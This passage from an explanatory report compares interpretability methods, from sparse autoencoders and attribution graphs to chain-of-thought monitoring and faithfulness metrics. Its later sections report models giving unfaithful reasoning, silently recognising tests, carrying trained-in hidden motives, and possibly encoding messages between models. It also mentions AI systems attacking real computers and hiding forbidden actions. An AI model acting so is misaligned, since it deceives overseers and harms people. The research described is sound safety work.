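A second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, allowed a more demanding test. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete sparse model, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too. A description that correctly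 predicts a new error is much better evidence of soundness than one that fits only the examples used to find it.

They also checked that removing a circuit ruined the model's performance on the task. However, they acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model. So unlike the points table, these explanations are not sound by construction. Zero weights make a sound explanation easier to find, but interpreting each of the three circuits by hand still took the researchers about a day's work.

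The loss of capability is large. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but requires more computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar capability, both to train and to run. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

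Later work has made the parts of a model easier to read without removing the trade-off. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can each be given a meaning, far more than in ordinary models. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that it is still hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even if every one of 10 million weights had a clear explanation, reading one per second without a break would take about 116 days.

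### Do people read readable models correctly?

A sound model can still leave readers with false beliefs. Logistic regression, which banks often use, is a standard example of a readable model. It adds up weighted features, then passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Because of the curve, a feature's weight determines how much a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the *odds*, not how much it adds to the probability. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

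In an example from Dervovic and colleagues, a model predicts the risk of a bad outcome, and one feature has a weight of 1.61. Raising this feature by one unit multiplies the odds by five. For Alice, whose risk is 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56, so her risk becomes 36%. Bob's risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. If a risk of 50% or more counts as high, the same change moves Bob into the high-risk group but not Alice, which few people would guess from the weight of 1.61.

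Dervovic and colleagues tested whether specialists could do better. They analysed the answers of 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase, who saw the weights of models with just two features. After some practice examples, the participants had to predict how a change in one feature would affect the output. Most could tell whether the output would rise or fall. When asked by how much, they most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones.

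The participants did much better when three straight lines replaced the S-shaped curve, so that a weight adds the same amount to the probability for nearly everyone (0.31 for both Alice and Bob). The proportion of correct answers about the size of a change was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). The same alteration lowered the ranking score of the best additive model in the credit comparison by only 0.003. But it also turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1, which could matter to a lender.

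The study may exaggerate the problem, because the participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at. Someone with the logistic formula and a calculator could have found the right answers. Still, a bank that publishes only its weights would put applicants in much the same position as the participants.

Curves can be hard to read too. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bike rentals. They got only 54% right using separate curves for different conditions, and 34% right using a rival format that shows interactions as coloured grids. The order of the two formats was not balanced across participants, so practice may explain some of the difference.

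When a model becomes too large to read is mostly a matter of convention. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even a full tree of depth six has 63 questions and 64 end points. For linear formulas, Rudin's rough limit of five to nine items is as reasonable a guide as any other, but the JPMorgan study suggests that even two weights can be too many if readers don't know how the model turns them into an output.

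A readable model gains soundness by restricting what the model can be, which may reduce its accuracy, depending on the task. The bank can measure any loss before deciding whether to accept it. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model and checking how much accuracy improves as the model becomes more complex. If the 500 trees predict repayment correctly for 84% of borrowers and the points table for 83%, using the table means one fewer correct prediction per hundred borrowers. The bank has no equally direct way to measure how much of a post hoc explanation is false, because repayment records show what borrowers did, not why the model gave them their scores.

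## Do tools that look inside language models avoid the trade-off?

A surrogate can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons, like the formula that reproduced the bank's loan scores from postcode when the model used income. Following the model's own calculation can rule this out, because if no path leads from postcode to the score, postcode doesn't affect it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain neural networks this way, by identifying the parts that produce an output and how they influence one another. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing one part of the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

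The developer of a language model has all its weights, and a printout of them would be a sound and complete explanation. But it would be useless to a reader, since even a small model has billions of weights. A readable account has to merge or leave out nearly all of them. Training a different model with few connections makes a shorter account possible, but that model is much less capable. Most other tools try to describe an existing model in fewer or more meaningful pieces.

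### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand of them. Individual activations are hard to interpret because many of the model's units, or neurons, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

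A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of *features*. A feature here is a pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the text contains the word "digital", rather than a fact about a loan applicant. Researchers build a sparse autoencoder in four steps.

1. Collect activations. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer for each token.
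2. Encode. For each feature i, calculate a weighted sum of the numbers in x and replace it with zero if it is below a threshold. The result, aᵢ, is the strength of the feature. A feature is *active* on a token if its strength is above zero.
3. Decode. Each feature has its own fixed list of numbers. Multiply each list by the feature's strength and add up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Train. Adjust the weights and the lists to make the following sum as small as possible:

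$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number and strength of the active features. LIME's formula has the same two parts, one for fidelity and one for size.

A single feature shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose its list of numbers, treated as a vector, has length 1, and the pattern is present in the activations with strength s. The sum is then (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder records a pattern of strength 1.0 as 0.8 and a pattern of strength 0.15 as 0. A higher λ gives the reader fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Newer penalties reduce the understatement of strong patterns, but their designers still have to decide how many weak patterns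 to leave out.

The list of possible features can also be very long. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. Larger autoencoders generally scored better on the paper's measures of feature quality. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token, but describing all of them in ten words each would take 160 million words.

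To measure how much the features miss, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. If the features captured everything that mattered, the model would predict text as well as before. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, posts on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, replacing the activations at just one layer usually left a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation.

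Many papers reported the damage in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction error, is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and to 10 with all the activations set to zero. The reconstruction is said to "recover" 95% of the loss because it avoids 95% of the increase caused by zeroing the activations, but lowering a model's loss from 2.4 to 2.0 may take a great deal of training. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that such percentages are misleading. He proposed judging autoencoders by how well they trade off the loss, expressed as lost computing, against how precisely people can state when each feature is active. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, cautioned in the same discussion that converting a loss into computing is difficult.

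### Reading the neurons themselves

Superposition may be less of an obstacle than researchers thought. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a network's own neurons are mostly readable, and that autoencoders lead people to study an approximation instead of the network. The best-known evidence for superposition included a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

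Measurements by Cammarata's colleagues at the start-up Goodfire give this view some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied an open language model with 35 billion weights. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others.

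A 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it sounds. If every tenfold increase in training computation lowered the loss by 10%, the model would perform about as well as one trained with just over half the computation. Many neurons also remain. In a model that used 200,000 neurons for each token, 7.8% would be 15,600, and a different set would remain for the next token.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which set of s connected components comes closest to the full model's output for a given input. This is close to measuring Rao's error function directly, with size counted in components instead of bits. A small set, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. A short explanation can therefore be good enough for someone who asks only why the model gave a word the highest probability,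 though this result does not cover the rest of the distribution.

Critics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a whole model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, a reader would still need to know how thousands of them combine to produce one word.

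### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to describe how features combine. Their main tool, a *transcoder*, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can replace them in the calculation. Replacing the neurons throughout a model with transcoder features produces a *replacement model*, a surrogate with the same overall structure as the original.

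The training formula again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model. With the largest transcoders, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Small reconstruction errors can also build up from one layer to the next.

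A surrogate that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining an output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer, they add an *error term* equal to whatever the features missed. If the neurons output 10 and the features supply 7, the error term supplies 3. They also freeze the model's *attention*, which determines which earlier tokens it copies information from. The attention pattern stays as it was when the original model ran on that prompt. The corrected surrogate then matches the original model exactly.

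Like the adding-up property of Shapley values, this exactness results from how the researchers construct the explanation, and it would hold even if the features were badly chosen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected model may use different mechanisms from the original. They compare it to an approximation that equals a function at one point but differs from it further away. The error terms are also unexplained, so the account includes the effect of the missing 3 on later steps but not what produced that 3.

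The corrected model can be drawn as an *attribution graph*, a diagram in which each node is a feature, a token of the prompt, an error term or a possible output, and each connection has a number for the direct effect of one node on another. One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes an invented acronym, continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter, and these lead to the output.

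The full graph is too large to read. About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore *prune* the graph, keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. With their usual settings, the pruned graph has a tenth as many nodes and accounts for 20% less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers sort similar features into labelled groups by hand. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

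Pruning makes the graph less complete, and grouping features can make it less sound. A box labelled "Digital" may contain features that respond to the word in different contexts, and its label is accurate only for the aspect that matters on this prompt. Freezing attention also leaves the graph incomplete, because it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting attention.

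Researchers can check the graph by changing features inside the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Most of their tests broadly agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. These tests are better evidence of soundness than matching outputs, though they support the main paths more than the exact numbers on the connections.

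Each graph also explains only one prompt. To describe how features interact in general, the researchers can calculate a fixed connection between every pair of features. Many of the strongest connections have no effect on real text, because the two features are never active together. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together makes the connections easier to interpret, but it also changes which of the relevant connections look important.

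### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured particularly clearly what is lost when an explanation is made shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used explanations of how a model works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. They trained 151 tiny language models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has about 8,300 weights, and on average the models get 99.92% of the possible inputs right.

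The model works by attending more to larger numbers and copying the numbers it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, for instance, 50 gets roughly 77% of the attention and 49 gets most of the rest.

A proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the model's weights. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 possible inputs and makes no use of the mechanism. A shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes that order has the most harmful effect possible. The shortest proofs use the whole mechanism. Any proof that relies on a simplified description of the model must assume that the parts left out do as much harm as possible.

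| Proof | Calculation steps (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof requires less calculation than the longest by a factor of about 70 million, but the accuracy it proves is nearly 30 percentage points lower. The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and all three guarantees are true. The shorter proofs give less precise guarantees, so someone who has only the shortest one cannot rule out that the model is wrong on 29% of inputs.

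The loss also depends on how closely the explanation matches the mechanism and on the proof technique. Across 102 kinds of proof, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. Without one refinement in how it handles the leftover parts, the shortest proof guarantees only 34.9% for about the same amount of calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism.

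Proof length is another imperfect measure of mental effort, because a computer carries out the steps. More seriously, the method may not work for large models. Trained networks contain small components that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where their effects combine in the worst possible way. If ten layers each add an independent error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues warn that these worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next, until the proof guarantees nothing useful.

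### Describing features and neurons in words

A sentence describing a feature is much easier to read than a graph or a proof. Because an autoencoder can have millions of features, researchers use language models to write these descriptions. A typical system shows the model passages on which a feature is active and asks what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system that does this at scale and five ways to score the descriptions.

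Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of single neurons in several ways. In one test, a separate model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

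Random text makes the first test fairly easy. The description "bad weather" would pass for a neuron that fires only on tornadoes, because few random passages mention the weather at all. When a neuron fires rarely, a description can also be highly accurate and still produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

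In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with what a model predicted from the description. When the neuron was firing strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Strong activity has the most effect on the model being explained and is also the easiest to describe, so a short description can leave out the weak activity without losing much. But even for strong activity, the description misses more than a quarter of the neuron's effect.

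### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to describe all of a token's activations at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models. The first turns the activations at one layer into a few paragraphs of text. The second estimates the activations from this text alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimates are close to the original activations.

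They score the recovery with the same formula as R². The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a preparatory stage in which the models learned from ordinary summaries, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. But the score measures only fidelity, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable to score well. The two models could in principle communicate in a private code. The researchers discourage this by starting from readable summaries and penalising the first model for straying too far from its original way of writing.

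The explanations still contain falsehoods. For a prompt about a man and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details usually fit the general theme. For example, the explanation of a passage about a royal dynasty might mention a king from that dynasty whom the passage never named. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

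Readers can check a false quotation against the prompt, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that its researchers read the explanations for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. In effect, they treat the explanations as sound only at a coarse level of detail.

Experiments on the model can confirm an explanation. The explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, so the explanation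 identified something that influences the rhyme but not the whole plan.

The tool has also produced evidence about whether models recognise tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations indicated that it suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The rate was higher in tests than in real conversations, as expected, but nobody can check individual cases against what the model really represented.

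The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* reports that the signal exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with a noise level of 4% for real use. At that level, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 40,000 false alarms. Comparing groups of conversations is therefore safer than drawing a conclusion from a single conversation.

Anthropic also tested whether auditors could discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the text tool succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, but auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

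Length is a problem here as well. The tool writes hundreds of tokens about each token it explains. At 300 tokens each, its explanations of a 1,000-token conversation would total 300,000 tokens for just one layer. Anthropic considers that running the tool on every token of a long transcript takes too much computation.

The *Jacobian lens*, a tool that needs less computation, lists words that correspond to concepts in a model's middle layers. For each layer, it averages the slopes that link the layer to the output across many positions in text, and it uses the resulting linear formula for every input. Very noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's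 reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary.

### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is the most readable account and needs no extra tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that developers should monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, the paper adds, and could become less useful if developers change how they train models.

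A model's chain of thought can be an unsound account of how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A chain of thought that omits the hint and justifies the answer in some other way gives the wrong cause, even if it sounds sensible.

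When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The model had described a valid way to add, but its explanation was unsound because it didn't match the model's own calculation.

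Written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot solve a problem without it, because the text is then part of the calculation. That protection may be weakening. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

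### Giving up on a complete account

In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. For years, the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

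According to Lindsey, translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now bases monitors of deployed models on tools of this kind. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The most readable tools are thus in practical use, although no one has yet shown that their individual statements are true.

Part of the reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An investigator who wants to know why a model did this needs a true explanation of one incident, which can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. For this purpose, even an unreliable translation can suggest useful hypotheses. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, text explanations suggested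 that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they could read these examples for themselves.

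## How is soundness measured when no true explanation is known?

If no explanation method is perfect by design, people have to choose between methods by testing them. These tests can't compare each explanation with the true one because, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out, anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need a method to estimate them.

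When no true explanation is known, researchers rely on indirect tests, and they disagree about which to use. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and adds that studies of these measures have repeatedly found many of the popular ones unreliable.

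### Matching outputs on new inputs

The simplest test is to run the model and a surrogate on inputs that were not used to build the surrogate, then compare their outputs. R² and Eshbaugh's linearity score both work this way. The test supports a definite conclusion about similar inputs. For example, if a surrogate makes the same loan decision as the model for 3,000 randomly chosen new applicants, the bank can be 95% confident that the two disagree on at most one in 1,000 applicants from the same population.

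Agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on every input. For models made of many trees, like the bank's, an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer can build the smallest single tree that always gives the same output as the model. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this search is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches the model on every input. The smallest matching tree may also be too large to read.

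The surrogate that reproduces loan scores from postcode would also pass the test. The test can't be applied to attributions, because they don't produce outputs.

### Why looking right is not evidence

People often judge an explanation by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. This tests the model and the explanation together. If an image classifier recognises birds partly by the sky behind them, a map that highlights only the bird will look right but be unsound. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects object outlines as a standard because a trained model may rely on shortcuts that differ greatly from human intuition.

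*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image and has no access to the model, with several methods for explaining image models. The edge detector's pictures looked very similar to some of the explanations and highlighted areas that seemed relevant to the model's answer.

### Removing the important features

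Another family of tests removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how the output changes. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's support for its answer when those features are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those features remain, so lower is better.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has missed payments, low income and high debt.

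| Facts present | Support for refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Low income and high debt | 0.4 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 0.8 |
| Missed payments only | 0.3 |
| Low income only | 0.4 |

One explanation consists of the missed payments and another consists of the low income. The first scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the missed payments lowers support by 0.5, while removing the low income lowers it by only 0.1. The second scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only the low income lowers support by 0.5, while keeping only the missed payments lowers it by 0.6.

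A third measure, *infidelity*, is the average squared difference between the changes in output that attribution scores predict and the actual changes. For the applicant who scored 0.41, LIME gave weights of −0.19 and −0.09, and the Shapley values were −0.175 and −0.075. If the test removes the missed payments, the low income or both, with equal probability, infidelity is 0.0009 for LIME and 0.00135 for the Shapley values, so LIME does better on this measure. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations also score how closely attributions add up to the total change in output. Shapley values always add up to it exactly, while LIME's weights for this applicant miss it by 0.03.

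Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that such tests require evaluators to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle these choices, so evaluators have to justify them by the claims in the explanation and its intended use.

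American lenders, for example, must send a notice listing the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. One study examined a US bank's proposed procedure for picking these reasons by their average Shapley-type contributions. The rules and purposes of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

### Unnatural inputs

Removing features also creates inputs unlike any the model has seen. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of this on an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with such photographs rather than from the loss of information.

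A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new models. The better the ranking, the faster the new models' accuracy should fall as more pixels are deleted. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a method called Guided Backprop did no better than ranking pixels at random. Only two methods, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better.

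Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining also has a drawback, because it tests new models and not the one that the explanation describes. Suppose the loan model uses income and ignores postcode. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use postcode instead and lose little accuracy. Income would then seem unimportant, although the original model depended on it.

Han and colleagues found that, without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the missing features. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ seems more important. But adding noise to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same amount to x₂, so x₁ seems more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that even for linear models, zeros and noise favour different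 attribution methods.

They found the same problem in large image classifiers, where changing the fill-in reordered the ranking of more than 15 methods. The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike real ones. None of the existing fill-ins they tried both removed the information and kept the images natural. They propose a new one, computed separately for each model, that does better on the two goals together. Until evaluators agree on a fill-in, someone can choose one that favours the method they want to win.

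### Randomizing the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a more basic requirement, that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network does. In their *sanity checks*, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

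Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed because its explanations hardly changed when the weights were random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the explanations were compared. A bird remained visible in the picture after several layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the positive and negative scores and the original ones fell to about zero.

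Later work showed that passing or failing a randomization-based sanity check is only weak evidence about whether an explanation method is sound. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that two patterns of random noise have almost no similarity, so an explanation made of random numbers gets an excellent score, which gives noisy methods an advantage.

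A sound explanation may also stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever weights the later layers have. In a removal test by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient, although it had done worse in the sanity checks.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed. The checks can still catch a method that ignores the model altogether, as the edge detector does.

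### Models whose workings are known

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model they already understand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug would cancel the reassurance of a normal temperature. In another, an input of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would, but some methods automatically give zero inputs a score of zero. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

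Planting a pattern in the data and training a model on it is less reliable, because the model may learn something else. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The models were about 99% accurate on the test images, so it is reasonable to assume that they used the shapes. But a model might recognise a square by a single corner, and a map showing only that corner would then score badly despite being correct.

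Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build artificial images, tables and time series from separate parts, remove one part at a time, and take the change in the trained model's output as that part's true importance. Because they generate the data, they can remove a bird's wing without leaving a hole in the picture. Nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations in this test.

Even a feature's true importance depends on how importance is defined. Suppose a model labels an image "bird" if it contains a beak or a wing. When an image contains both, removing either one alone doesn't change the label, so both have a true importance of zero if importance is measured by removing one feature at a time. A method that gives each feature half the credit would score lower, even though its answer is equally defensible.

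In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang compared LIME and SHAP with exact formulas extracted from small ReLU networks trained on real German credit data. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. For each of 50 applicants, they compared the five most important features in the formula with those from LIME and SHAP. With 634 regions, LIME put an average of 13% of its top five features in the correct position and SHAP put 19%, which is less than one feature per applicant for either method. As the number of regions rose from 11 to 634, the share of top-five features on which LIME and SHAP agreed in both position and sign fell from 82% to 24%.

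These figures support the view that local explanations become less reliable as models become more complicated, but they may overstate the errors. The exact formula describes only the applicant's own region, while LIME and SHAP summarise larger changes that cross into other regions, so some of the disagreement may come from this difference in scope rather than from mistakes in either explanation.

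### Measured curves of fidelity against size

Plotting fidelity against size shows how much fidelity a longer explanation gains. *ReasonX* (2026) did this with decision trees as surrogates. Trees fitted around one input tended to have high fidelity while staying fairly small, but trees fitted to the whole model had to be more complex to match it well.

The curves in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* seem to show that longer explanations score better with some methods and worse with others. FLEX, the paper's method, gives each label a linear formula. The fidelity scores below measure how well a surrogate ranks cases with the model's label ahead of cases without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

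| Data | Small tree | Larger tree | FLEX, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.858 (about 3 features) | 0.764 (about 20) | 0.969 |
| Yeast genes | 0.828 (about 6 features) | 0.741 (about 50) | 0.964 |

These curves are hard to compare because the trees were tested on new data, but FLEX was tested on the data used to fit it. A surrogate with more features can fit more of the chance patterns in its own data, which raises its score there but doesn't help with new cases. The email dataset had 1,001 features and an average of only 64 positive examples per label, so FLEX had many chance patterns to fit. The trees overfit as they grew, so their scores on new data fell. FLEX's curve might also peak and fall on new data, but finding out would require fitting every method on one half of the data and scoring them all on the other.

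How sound a surrogate appears also depends on the measure used. When FLEX explained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on a genomics dataset, it scored 0.98 for ranking and reproduced every label the model had assigned. But only 36% of the labels FLEX assigned matched the model's. This surrogate is therefore much worse for predicting the model's labels than its ranking score suggests.

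### Errors that an average hides

A surrogate can do well on every new case tested and still fail when the mix of cases changes. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a version of this. Suppose an explanation, used as a predictor, has an average loss within ε₀ of the true model's, but in some region A its loss is higher by at least δ on average. Now draw a fraction λ of the inputs from A and the rest as before. On the new mixture, the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least

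$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

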